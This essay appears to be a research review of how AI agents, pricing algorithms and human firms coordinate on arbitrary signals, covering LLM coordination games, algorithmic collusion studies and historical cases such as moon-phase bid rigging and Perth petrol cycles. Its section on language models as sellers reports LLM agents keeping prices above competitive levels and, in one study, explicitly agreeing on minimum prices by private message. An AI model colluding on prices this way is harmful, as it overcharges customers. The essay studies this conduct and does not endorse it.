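De Marzo and colleagues found that β tends to fall as groups get larger, so each model has a group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. They estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, though all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

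The random starting opinions are somewhat like a sunspot, since they can determine what a thousand agents end up choosing. But the agents were following a visible majority, not an outside event. The experiment also had no payoffs, so we can't tell from it whether the agents conformed because they expected to gain by it.

### A light with no agreed meaning

Agents must also interpret an arbitrary signal the same way to coordinate on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

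Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability c, signalling earns an average of 20c − 10 points, which is more than 5 only if c is above 75%. Nothing in the game links the light to either animal, so Alice has little reason to be that confident.

Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean a dog and described this as the natural convention. Gemini could coordinate with its own copies, because they shared its reading, but not with models that read the light differently. Some other models did worse when they knew their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but did so in only about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that it was playing an identical copy. In the rest of those cases, it turned the light on regardless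 of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Alice controls the light, so it is a message, and this was not a sunspot experiment. But it does show that two models can each treat a different arbitrary reading of the light as obvious.

Newer models can do better when they have time to work on the problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for games such as Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and to improve the programs through self-play. In one kitchen, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points with the partner they were written alongside and 191 with partners from separate runs. For neural networks trained in the usual way, the figures were 172 and 36. The models' programs also managed to form conventions during play, which some kitchens require. So agents like these might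 agree on a meaning for a random signal within a single game, even if they started without a shared one.

### The number on the badge

The experiment closest to a direct sunspot test is in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Agents were put in groups of four, and each decided independently whether to participate in a task. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f was the share that participated, so the loss was lowest when about a third took part. Each prompt could also include an irrelevant identifier, a long random number like those computer systems attach to users and records.

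When each agent had its own identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as if every agent had participated with probability one-third. When all four agents shared an identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The models behaved as if they converted the identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and participated if it was below one-third. With no identifier, 39% of the GPT-6 groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance, so identical prompts alone did not explain the unanimity.

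An irrelevant shared number therefore made the agents act together, but this was not a sunspot equilibrium, because an agent that expected the others to follow the number would do the opposite. If all four participate, the loss is 0.44, and any one of them could cut it to 0.17 by staying out. If none participates, the loss is 0.11, and one agent could cut it to 0.007 by joining.

The agents probably used the identifier in place of a private coin toss. The prompt presented it as the agent's own and did not mention that others had it too. When agents saw both a personal identifier and a shared record number, they used the personal one and the group did well. Ezaki and colleagues also told agents to choose randomly and independently. This made unanimous choices less common, but 61% of the GPT-6 groups and 69% of the Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

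Two other results matter more for sunspots. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini Flash models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. These models come from rival companies and had no contact, but they interpreted a random number the same way, presumably without anybody intending it. Models that used different rules agreed less. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was more likely to participate if the number was divisible by three. This was an exploratory comparison of single answers, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different models.

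Agents could also respond to the time without being given a clock, because some systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation. Agents with different identifiers from the same millisecond participated about 94% of the time, because the leading digits made all their fractions small. In a further test, GPT-6 Sol would usually participate at a target of 1 in 145 if its identifier came from 2026, but not if it came from 2036.

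Other studies test this less directly. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) gave random numbers to pairs of GPT-4o agents in four games, as a baseline for research on hidden messages. They do not say whether both agents saw the same numbers, and they compared average levels of cooperation, which can't show whether particular numbers led to particular actions. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) found that a relaxed form of correlated equilibrium described the choices of GPT-5 models better overall than a standard formula that assumes independent play. But their formula has an adjustable parameter for every action of every player, so the better fit is weak evidence of correlation.

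### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which language models see a random public announcement and then play a game with several equilibria. The field moves fast, though, so such a study could easily have been missed. The test would be simple to run, and the Berlin number-matching game is a good starting point. Under its payoffs, a group is free to follow a signal or ignore it, and the game's safe middle option makes the difference easy to measure.

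The experimenter would have to replace the numbers, because models pick some numbers more often than others and may have read about the original experiment. Agents could instead choose among 11 positions along a line, each with an invented name. The original payoffs would remain, ranging from 200 points each for agents who choose the same position to nothing for agents at opposite ends. The experimenter would reassign the names for each group and shuffle the list separately for each agent, so that copies of the same model could not coordinate by choosing a word they favour or the first item on the list. Groups of six would play 80 rounds, as in the Berlin experiment, and a computer would draw the signals.

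One set of groups would see a signal with an obvious meaning, the name of one of the two end positions. Another set would see the word "green" or "violet", which names no position. The experimenter could not know in advance which end a group would associate with "green", so the test would be whether the group's average position differed between green and violet rounds. First-round results would show whether the models already shared an interpretation of the words, and later rounds would show whether they could develop one.

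The hardest problem is that language models tend to treat anything in a prompt as relevant, or even as an instruction. The experimenter should therefore tell every agent how the computer draws the signal, and ask questions to check that the agent understands the signal doesn't affect the payoffs. They would also vary what agents know about their partner's signal. The table shows the expected choices when the signal names an end position.

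| What the agent sees and knows | An agent that simply reacts to the signal | An agent that thinks about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Probably the middle | Probably the middle |
| A signal that both agents see | The end it names | The end it names, if it expects the partner to follow |
| A signal that the partner does not see | The end it names | Probably the middle |
| Its own signal, unrelated to the partner's | The end it names | Probably the middle |

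Only the last two rows can distinguish agents that copy the signal by reflex from agents that follow it because they expect the other to do so. Copying by reflex would also lower their scores, because two agents that copied unrelated signals would choose opposite ends half the time and average 100 points, instead of the 200 they could earn by staying in the middle.

Some groups should have six copies of one model, some three copies each of two models, and some six models from different developers. Only some agents should be told who their partners are, because that information changed GPT-5.2's behaviour so much in the cat and dog game. Copies will often match even without a signal, so the experimenter should measure how much choices change with the signal rather than how often the agents agree. The number of groups matters more than the number of rounds, because members of a group influence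 one another. Fifty groups per treatment would take 24,000 model responses, which is affordable for smaller models.

A companion experiment could test private suggestions with the game of chicken described earlier. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so obedience alone would prove little. Some groups should therefore get a bad device, such as one that always tells both agents to stand firm, even though each would do better by yielding if the other obeyed. People in the laboratory learned to ignore such advice. A model that obeyed the good device but not the bad one would be responding to what it expected the other agent to do, not just following instructions.

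Models would probably follow a public signal that named an option, since they are good at finding prominent answers. Their response to a colour is harder to predict, because Hayler's models interpreted a light differently from one another, and only some of Ezaki's interpreted a long number the same way.

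## Do pricing algorithms collude by means of irrelevant signals?

Economists have shown in many simulations that pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement. Hardly any of these programs relied on an irrelevant signal. Some learned to punish price cuts, and others made matching mistakes that hid the benefits of undercutting. An irrelevant signal could also help keep prices high, but where undercutting wins customers, it would work only in combination with punishment or a mistake.

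### Why a signal is not enough

Much of this research uses a market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made standard in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to make. If one seller charges p and the other charges r, the first sells to a share of customers equal to

e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1).

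The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. The cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. If the sellers meet only once, both charge about 1.47 in the only Nash equilibrium. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged about 1.92.

Ruling out bad prices one after another leads to the same equilibrium. If the rival charged so much that nobody bought from it, a seller's best price would be about 1.80. Its best price would be lower against a cheaper rival, so 1.80 always earns more than any higher price, and a rational seller never goes above it. A seller that expects its rival to stay at or below 1.80 should charge at most 1.61. The rival can work this out too, which lowers the limit to 1.53, then 1.50, then 1.48. Similar reasoning rules out prices below 1.47.

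A public signal can't change this, just as it couldn't in the earlier game where undercutting was always more profitable. If the signal were an instruction to both sellers to charge 1.92, for example, a seller certain that its rival would follow it would still earn more by charging 1.66.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) extends this reasoning to learning programs. The result covers any program that almost stops using a price once some other price would have earned more in nearly every round so far. When two such programs compete, they end up charging close to the competitive price in almost every round. This holds even if the programs see an outside signal with a finite number of values and learn separately for each value. For example, if two such sellers kept separate records for each hour of the day, their prices would still fall to about 1.47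 at every hour.

Many standard learning programs belong to this class. The programs that Calvano and colleagues used do not, because they take future profits into account. They may avoid a price cut that would raise profits today if it would lower them later.

The result also need not hold for programs that meet only a weaker standard, which is that no single fixed price would have earned more in the long run. Nisan and Zerah prove that some such programs can reach arbitrarily high prices in a version of the market where every customer must buy from one of the two sellers.

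A simpler market shows how a signal could help such programs. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and all customers buy from the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal. Every day a public random draw picks a price, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 4 a quarter of the time. If both sellers charge that price, the average price is 2 and each earns an average of 1 a day. Now suppose one seller switches to a fixed price while the other keeps following the draw. A price just under 4 would win all the customers on a quarter of days, a price just under 2 on half of days, and a price just under 1 every day. Each would earn slightly less than 1 a day on average. A program that compares its earnings only with those of fixed prices would therefore detect no gain from abandoning the draw.

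This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker notion mentioned earlier, and the draw is a true extrinsic signal. The equilibrium holds only if sellers don't consider slightly undercutting whatever price the draw names, which would earn a seller almost 2. There is also no sign that ordinary programs would find such a scheme by themselves. Nisan and Zerah ran two standard programs of this kind in the market with the formula above, without an outside signal, and both moved to the competitive price.

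### Punishing price cuts

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. A seller's situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous round. After each round, its program applied the rule

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation),

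where α sets the speed of learning. Each program chose among 15 prices, at first mostly at random and later by picking the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told the programs to cooperate. By Nisan and Zerah's summary, they typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

To find out what was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one seller to cut its price. The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices climbed back. The 0.95 in the formula makes this possible because it lets a program learn that undercutting is followed by low profits.

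Forcing one seller to cut its price can make the other seller's punishment look stronger than it is. A seller that simply charged its best price each time would also respond to a cut with a cut, since its best price is 1.61 when the other charges 1.80 but 1.53 when the other charges 1.61. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) corrected for this in their own experiment with Q-learners and found that this ordinary response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment when the other seller could see the cut.

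As noted earlier, punishment can make it possible to coordinate on a sunspot, though it isn't one itself. Suppose two sellers can each charge only a high or a low price. They earn 0.9 each if both price high and 0.2 each if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A lamp that both can see shows green at random on half of all days. The sellers price high on green days and low on the others, and if either undercuts, both price low forever.

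Undercutting on a green day brings an extra 0.1. From then on the seller earns 0.2 a day instead of an average of 0.55, a loss of 0.35 a day. If it values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, it prefers to follow the lamp as long as

0.1 ≤ 0.35 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.22. Customers would then pay more on green days for no reason connected with costs or demand.

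But the sellers would do better to ignore the lamp and always price high. They would earn 0.9 a day, and δ would need to be only 0.125, because a seller would have more to lose by undercutting. Sellers that can punish each other therefore have little use for an irrelevant signal, unless they use it to decide something that punishment alone doesn't settle, such as whose turn it is to win a contract.

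*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), a paper on Q-learning, comes close to testing whether pricing algorithms would use an irrelevant signal. It reports that sellers could keep prices high while responding to random changes in demand, and that they charged less in booms than in slumps only if both sellers could observe the changes. Demand is a fundamental, so these changes were not a sunspot. An experimenter could test for sunspot coordination by showing the algorithms the same random variable without letting it affect demand.

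Public signals also play a role in the theoretical model in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), where firms choose how much to produce and remember a limited number of recent signals. Under certain conditions, including enough patience, a long enough memory and accurate enough signals, the firms' learning rule always leads to profits above the competitive level. These are imperfect reports of what the firms did, and the firms use them to detect cheating, so the signals are not sunspots. A random number would take up memory without providing any evidence of cheating.

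### Making the same mistake together

Pricing programs that can't punish each other may still end up charging high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners with no memory of past prices. Each keeps one estimate of how profitable each price is. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. After each round, it updates only the estimate for the price it charged.

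This simplified run uses the payoffs from the lamp example. Each seller moves its estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way towards what it earned, and ignores future profits. At the start, A's estimates are 0.90 for the high price and 0.89 for the low one, and B's are 0.90 and 0.80.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards (high, low) | B's estimates afterwards (high, low) |
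|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, as an experiment | High | 0.900, 0.901 | 0.810, 0.800 |
| 2 | Low | High | 0.900, 0.911 | 0.729, 0.800 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 0.900, 0.840 | 0.729, 0.740 |
| 4 | High | Low | 0.810, 0.840 | 0.729, 0.766 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.810, 0.776 | 0.729, 0.709 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.819, 0.776 | 0.746, 0.709 |

Both sellers then keep pricing high until another experiment disrupts the pattern. In every round, each seller would have earned more from the low price than the high one, given what its rival charged, but the programs never make that comparison. When both price low, their estimates for the low price fall, while their estimates for the high price still largely reflect the time when both priced high. Both therefore return to the high price at about the same time.

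Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers' estimates move together without an outside signal because each seller's earnings depend on both prices. They prove that the coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all prices equally fast, because then no estimate becomes more outdated than the others.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) use even simpler programs in *The Illusion of Collusion* to work out when this kind of mistake can last. Each program tracks only its average profit at the high price and at the low price. It has no information about its rival, including whether one exists.

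Let h be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which the rival also priced high, and l the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also priced low. With the same payoffs as before, the high price has earned 0.9h on average, and the low price has earned 0.2l + (1 − l), or 1 − 0.8l. The high price therefore looks better if

0.9h + 0.8l > 1.

If the two sellers' choices are unrelated, h and l add up to 1, so the left-hand side is always below 1 and the low price looks better. The high price can look better only if the sellers tend to make the same choice at the same time.

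Two identical programs that never randomise always end up pricing high. They start with the same information, so they make the same choice, earn the same amount and remain identical. Neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other, so each compares only the 0.9 it earns when both price high with the 0.2 it earns when both price low.

Suppose instead that the programs never stop experimenting, and that both currently favour the high price but choose at random 10% of the time. Each one's rival then prices high 95% of the time, so each earns an average of 0.855 from the high price and 0.96 from the low one, and eventually switches to the low price. Douglas and colleagues prove that a broad class of such programs never settle on high prices in the long run, provided that their probabilities of choosing each price converge. These programs give every past round equal weight. Banchio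 and Mantegazza's Q-learners give more weight to recent rounds, which is probably why they can keep returning to high prices while still experimenting.

Programs that gradually stop experimenting can settle on either the high price or the low one, depending on luck in the early rounds. In one version, both programs choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to whichever price has earned more. The chance that both commit to the high price falls exponentially as the trial period gets longer.

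Programs that don't randomise can also make this mistake when they aren't identical. In simulations with two programs of the same type but different settings, both learned to prefer the high price in 41% of 73,000 games. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, both did so in 38% of 71,000 games.

These results suggest one way a meaningless shared input could raise prices. The proof for programs that keep experimenting assumes that they randomise independently. Two copies of one program with the same random seed would experiment in the same rounds and try the same prices, so they would behave like identical programs that never randomise. They would end up pricing high, although the seed carries no information about costs or demand. This follows from the mathematics, but Douglas and colleagues didn't test it. The outcome wouldn't be a sunspot equilibrium, since either seller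 could earn more by undercutting, though neither program would learn this.

To test whether it matters that sellers keep meeting, Arslan and colleagues let some Q-learning sellers keep the same partner throughout and regularly gave others a new one at random. Keeping the same partner raised average profits over the training period by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. By the end of training, the effect had largely disappeared where sellers could see their rival's prices, but it persisted where they couldn't. A seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so something other than punishment must have kept those prices high. Spontaneous coupling is a plausible explanation, but only about half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from it came true. The experiment also varied whether sellers could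 exchange messages, but it did not include an outside signal.

### High prices in even rounds

Douglas and colleagues also give an example in which the number of the round keeps the high price looking attractive. Both sellers price high with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds, but otherwise choose independently. With the payoffs used so far, the average earnings are as follows.

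| Price | All rounds | Even rounds only | Odd rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Low | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The low price earns more on average than the high price in both even and odd rounds, but less across all rounds, because a seller tends to charge the two prices in different rounds. About 98% of its low prices fall in odd rounds, when the rival often prices low too. Two-thirds of its high prices fall in even rounds, when the rival almost always prices high. A seller that compares only overall averages therefore attributes to its own high price profit that comes from the rival's high prices in even rounds.

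On average, each seller prices high in 75% of rounds. If they did so regardless of the round number, the high price would earn 0.675 and the low price 0.80, and the mistake would disappear.

The round number is an extrinsic signal, and prices vary with it. But the sellers are not in a sunspot equilibrium, because each earns about 0.71 per round and either seller could raise this to 0.80 by always pricing low. The loser in Foster and Vohra's matching-pennies example was in a similar position.

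Douglas and colleagues designed this pattern to show that constant experimenting doesn't guarantee competition if a program's probabilities never settle down. No program learned it. It also requires an odd kind of seller, whose behaviour depends on the round number but whose record of earnings does not. A business could create one by accident if, say, a scheduling tool cut prices at weekends while a separate learning program averaged profits over the whole week. If two competing shops did this, both might conclude that high prices pay. Keeping separate records for weekdays and weekends would correct the mistake, for the same reason that Nisan and Zerah's sellers can't use a clock to keep prices high.

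### Changing prices at the same moment

Most of these simulations assume that both sellers choose prices simultaneously. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let Q-learners change prices at random times instead. Whenever one Q-learner changed its price, the other did so at the same moment with probability q.

Programs without memory needed this common timing to keep prices high. When they always moved together, they often did so, but when q was zero, their profits were close to the competitive level. In one run with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues let the programs move together for 100,000 updates and then made their timing independent. After that, both priced low most of the time.

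The table of estimates above helps explain why. Prices recovered there because both sellers returned to the high price in round 6. If A alone had been able to move, it would have earned nothing from the high price and might have returned to the low price before B could join it.

Programs that remembered their rival's prices depended less on timing to keep prices high. When they knew the rival's average price since their own last update, high prices were still fragile unless the programs usually updated at the same time. Programs that knew the rival's current price kept prices high and punished price cuts even when they never updated at the same time.

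A shared clock can therefore support high prices without indicating what price to charge. Two programs that both run on the hour would change their prices at the same time, even though the hour has nothing to do with costs or demand. This still isn't a sunspot equilibrium, because the price doesn't depend on what the clock shows.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices from written instructions, without long training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in the standard two-seller market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level. They mentioned worries about price wars in their written plans. Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went.

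Wording in a model's instructions that doesn't affect costs or demand is technically extrinsic, but the model may respond to it directly, regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

Lee adapted this experiment to markets with four sellers, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, some with four copies of one model and others with a mixture. He ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers captured in the last 50 rounds.

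| Sellers | Share of the gap captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. These sellers did not compete harder than the rest.

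A focal point explains much of what happened in the Gemini markets. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller opened at exactly 2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 rounds and then stopped moving, but in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets they stayed at 3.00. Each seller in those four markets earned about 0.03 per round, less than half of what it would have earned under competition. By the demand formula, a single seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49. The models nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave.

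These four markets harmed both customers and sellers, and neither costs nor demand explains why prices stayed at 3.00. But 3.00 is a focal point rather than a sunspot, because copies of this model choose it when they have no price history, and it is the same in every run.

All four sellers in each market saw the same extrinsic signal, the round number at the start of each prompt. Lee did not vary it independently of the game. It changed every round, but in 113 of the 220 markets prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 rounds, so it can't have had much influence on prices that had settled. Most of the other markets included GPT, and Lee attributes their constant price movement to the sellers' reactions to one another.

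Punishment doesn't fully explain the high prices either. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices in the next round only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and earned considerably more, yet average prices stayed well above the competitive level.

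Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied how differences between sellers affect prices. Their sellers ran on an open model from DeepSeek. Two copies told to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of the two valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when only one could see its rival's past prices. Prices were still 21% above the competitive level when the researchers paired a larger model with a smaller one.

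These sellers also saw the current round number, and again the experimenters did not test its effect. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Two sellers whose prices rose and fell together with a signal would also have met this condition, so meeting it did not show that prices were steady. But in the run with two patient sellers that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, each seller's price varied by only about a cent after settling.

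Arslan and colleagues also repeated their partner experiment with small language models that had not been trained in the market. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two Qwen models charged more if they kept the same partner. The results were inconsistent when the prompt included that price, and models from two other families charged high prices whether or not their partner changed. A general tendency to choose high prices could explain the results for those two families without any coordination.

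In some experiments, the sellers had more direct ways to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which showed what their rivals were charging. Anthropic doesn't mention any signal unrelated to the market.

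A shared model could also link the sellers that use it. *LLM Collusion*, a theoretical paper by Cao and Hu, assumes that such a model has some tendency to recommend high prices and that retraining changes this tendency over time. Under these assumptions, high prices can persist if the model's recommendations follow the tendency closely enough; otherwise, prices become competitive in the long run. The shared tendency works somewhat like the device in a correlated equilibrium, but it isn't pure chance, because it comes from the model's training.

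None of these experiments gave language models a random public signal and checked whether their prices followed it. Lee's all-DeepSeek markets would be a good place to test this, because under identical conditions half settled near the competitive price and half settled higher, between 1.6 and 2.2. Arifovic and Jiang's depositors responded most strongly to random forecasts in this kind of situation. An experimenter could add a randomly chosen word to every seller's prompt in each round, starting with the first, and compare prices after each word. As a control, sellers in some markets would see different words from one another.

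## Have sellers in real markets used arbitrary signals to keep prices high?

Yes, but the clear cases involve people, not algorithms. In the 1950s, American manufacturers used the phase of the moon to decide who would win contracts. Around 2010, petrol stations in Perth, Australia, began raising prices together on Thursdays. Pricing software has since pushed prices up on Amazon and at German petrol stations, but the sellers using it seem to have responded mainly to one another's prices.

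| Case | What the sellers coordinated on | Who chose it | Was there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment, US, 1950s | The phase of the moon | The firms' executives | Yes, made in secret meetings |
| Petrol, Perth, from 2009 | The day of the week | Mostly the largest retailer, by example | None known |
| Nasdaq shares, until 1994 | A habit of avoiding certain prices | Unknown | Disputed |
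| Amazon sellers, around 2019 | Rivals' prices, with increases often at night | Each seller, from the options in its software | None known |
| Petrol, Germany, from 2017 | Probably rivals' prices | Each station's software | None known |

### Bidding by the moon

General Electric, Westinghouse and three smaller rivals sold heavy electrical equipment to public bodies and power companies, which asked for secret bids and expected the firms to compete. Instead, the firms agreed beforehand who would bid lowest. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017), they chose the low bidder by the phase of the moon on the date of the bid, and the others asked for slightly higher prices.

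The phase of the moon was an extrinsic signal because everyone could see it, it kept changing, and it had no effect on the cost of a circuit breaker. The executives used it the way the simulated fishing boats used the number to decide when to fish, except that the executives agreed in meetings on what their signal meant.

Once the firms had agreed on a rota based on the phases of the moon, each could work out when it was its turn to bid low without telephoning the others, and the changing winners looked like the result of competition. The firms still met 25 times between November 1958 and October 1959. They had plenty left to discuss, since the rota didn't settle the price or stop a firm from bidding low out of turn.

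"Phase of the moon" may have been partly a nickname for the bidding system. Time's *The Great Conspiracy* describes it simply as a rotation in which each firm knew when to bid low, which the firms could have run equally well with an ordinary calendar.

The scheme lasted for about seven years and covered more than $175 million of bids a year. It ended after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, noticed that supposedly secret bids were identical. Seven executives went to jail, and *Rigged Prices*, a 1961 newspaper report, puts the total fines for 29 companies and 44 executives at $1,924,500.

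### Thursdays in Perth

Nobody has found an agreement of this kind among petrol stations in Perth. Under a state scheme called Fuelwatch, stations had to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and keep to them for 24 hours. The government published all the prices, so retailers could see exactly what their rivals had charged, but they had to choose the next day's price without knowing what their rivals would charge. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) analysed about 1.6 million of these prices, from 2001 to the start of 2015.

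Prices moved in cycles. Most stations raised them by about 11 cents a litre in one go and then cut them a little each day to win customers. Raising prices was harder than cutting them, because a station that raised its price alone had to keep that price for a day. By one estimate that Byrne and de Roos cite, a station that raises its price by 1% loses about a fifth of its sales. Until 2009, stations typically kept cutting until prices were close to the wholesale cost. The timing of the next increase therefore depended on a fundamental, and it could come on any day of the week.

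BP, the largest retailer, had about 22% of the stations. It changed this pattern over three years.

| Period | BP | Its main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Raises prices on Wednesdays | Follow on Thursdays |
| August to November 2009 | Keeps to Wednesdays | Caltex moves to Fridays and the others follow |
| December 2009 to February 2010 | Switches to Fridays | The cycle becomes unstable |
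| One week in March 2010 | Skips Wednesday and raises prices at 38 stations on Thursday | Move to Thursdays the following week |
| March 2010 to August 2012 | Leads on Wednesdays with fewer and fewer stations | Raise prices on Thursdays |
| After August 2012 | Raises prices on Thursdays | Raise prices on Thursdays |

Persisting was expensive for BP, whose stations charged 10% to 15% more than their rivals for two days of every week from August to November 2009.

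In six separate weeks between 2010 and 2012, BP raised its prices on Thursday instead of leading the increase on Wednesday. Byrne and de Roos interpret these weeks as experiments. In the first, Caltex also raised its prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. They had evidently been responding to BP's Wednesday prices rather than to the day of the week. In the next two experiments, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Thursday without waiting for another company to go first.

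BP chose its Wednesday prices as a message to its rivals. After August 2012 there was no such message, but the retailers still raised their prices together every Thursday. This may be the closest thing to a sunspot equilibrium documented among real sellers, although a weekday is perfectly predictable and a sunspot usually isn't. Each retailer had a reason to choose Thursday because it expected the others to do so. It's unlikely that Thursday simply suited them all, since BP had long preferred Wednesdays and the others had raised prices on Fridays for months.

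The day determined when prices rose, but not by how much. From March 2010, the big retailers also converged on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day. The six cuts after Thursday's peak totalled 12 cents, so raising the peak by a cent raised every other day's price by a cent too. BP used its Wednesday prices to move the peak. For each of the other big retailers, the typical Thursday price exactly matched BP's price from the day before in at least 90% of weeks. BP's Wednesday margin over the wholesale price rose from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

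The average margin across the whole cycle rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia. Relative to other cities, Perth's rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the data used. We can't tell how much of this was due to Thursdays, because the 2-cent rule and BP's lead operated at the same time. But Thursday margins kept growing after BP stopped leading, from about 16 cents to 19 cents by January 2015. A station that charged a cent or two more than the others on Thursday usually made a larger cut on Friday, so retailers could try slightly higher prices without much risk.

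Byrne and de Roos can't rule out telephone calls between the retailers. In the University of Melbourne's *Study shows “tacit collusion” between retailers inflates the price of petrol*, Byrne said he and de Roos were not suggesting explicit collusion. A later Australian study, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, found that timing can replace bargaining. BP and Coles raised their prices first, and Woolworths followed a few hours later, after winning extra customers as its reward for going along with the increase. Byrne contrasts this with a petrol cartel in Quebec, whose members made as many as 65 calls in a day to arrange one increase.

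### The missing eighths

Sellers can keep prices high through an arbitrary habit that doesn't depend on any signal. In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock market Nasdaq quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer offered to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, so the spread was at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at those quotes and sold them immediately would have lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

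The dealers' choice to avoid odd eighths was arbitrary, because avoiding even eighths would have produced the same minimum spread. But they avoided odd eighths every day, whatever happened outside the market, so this was a convention and not a sunspot.

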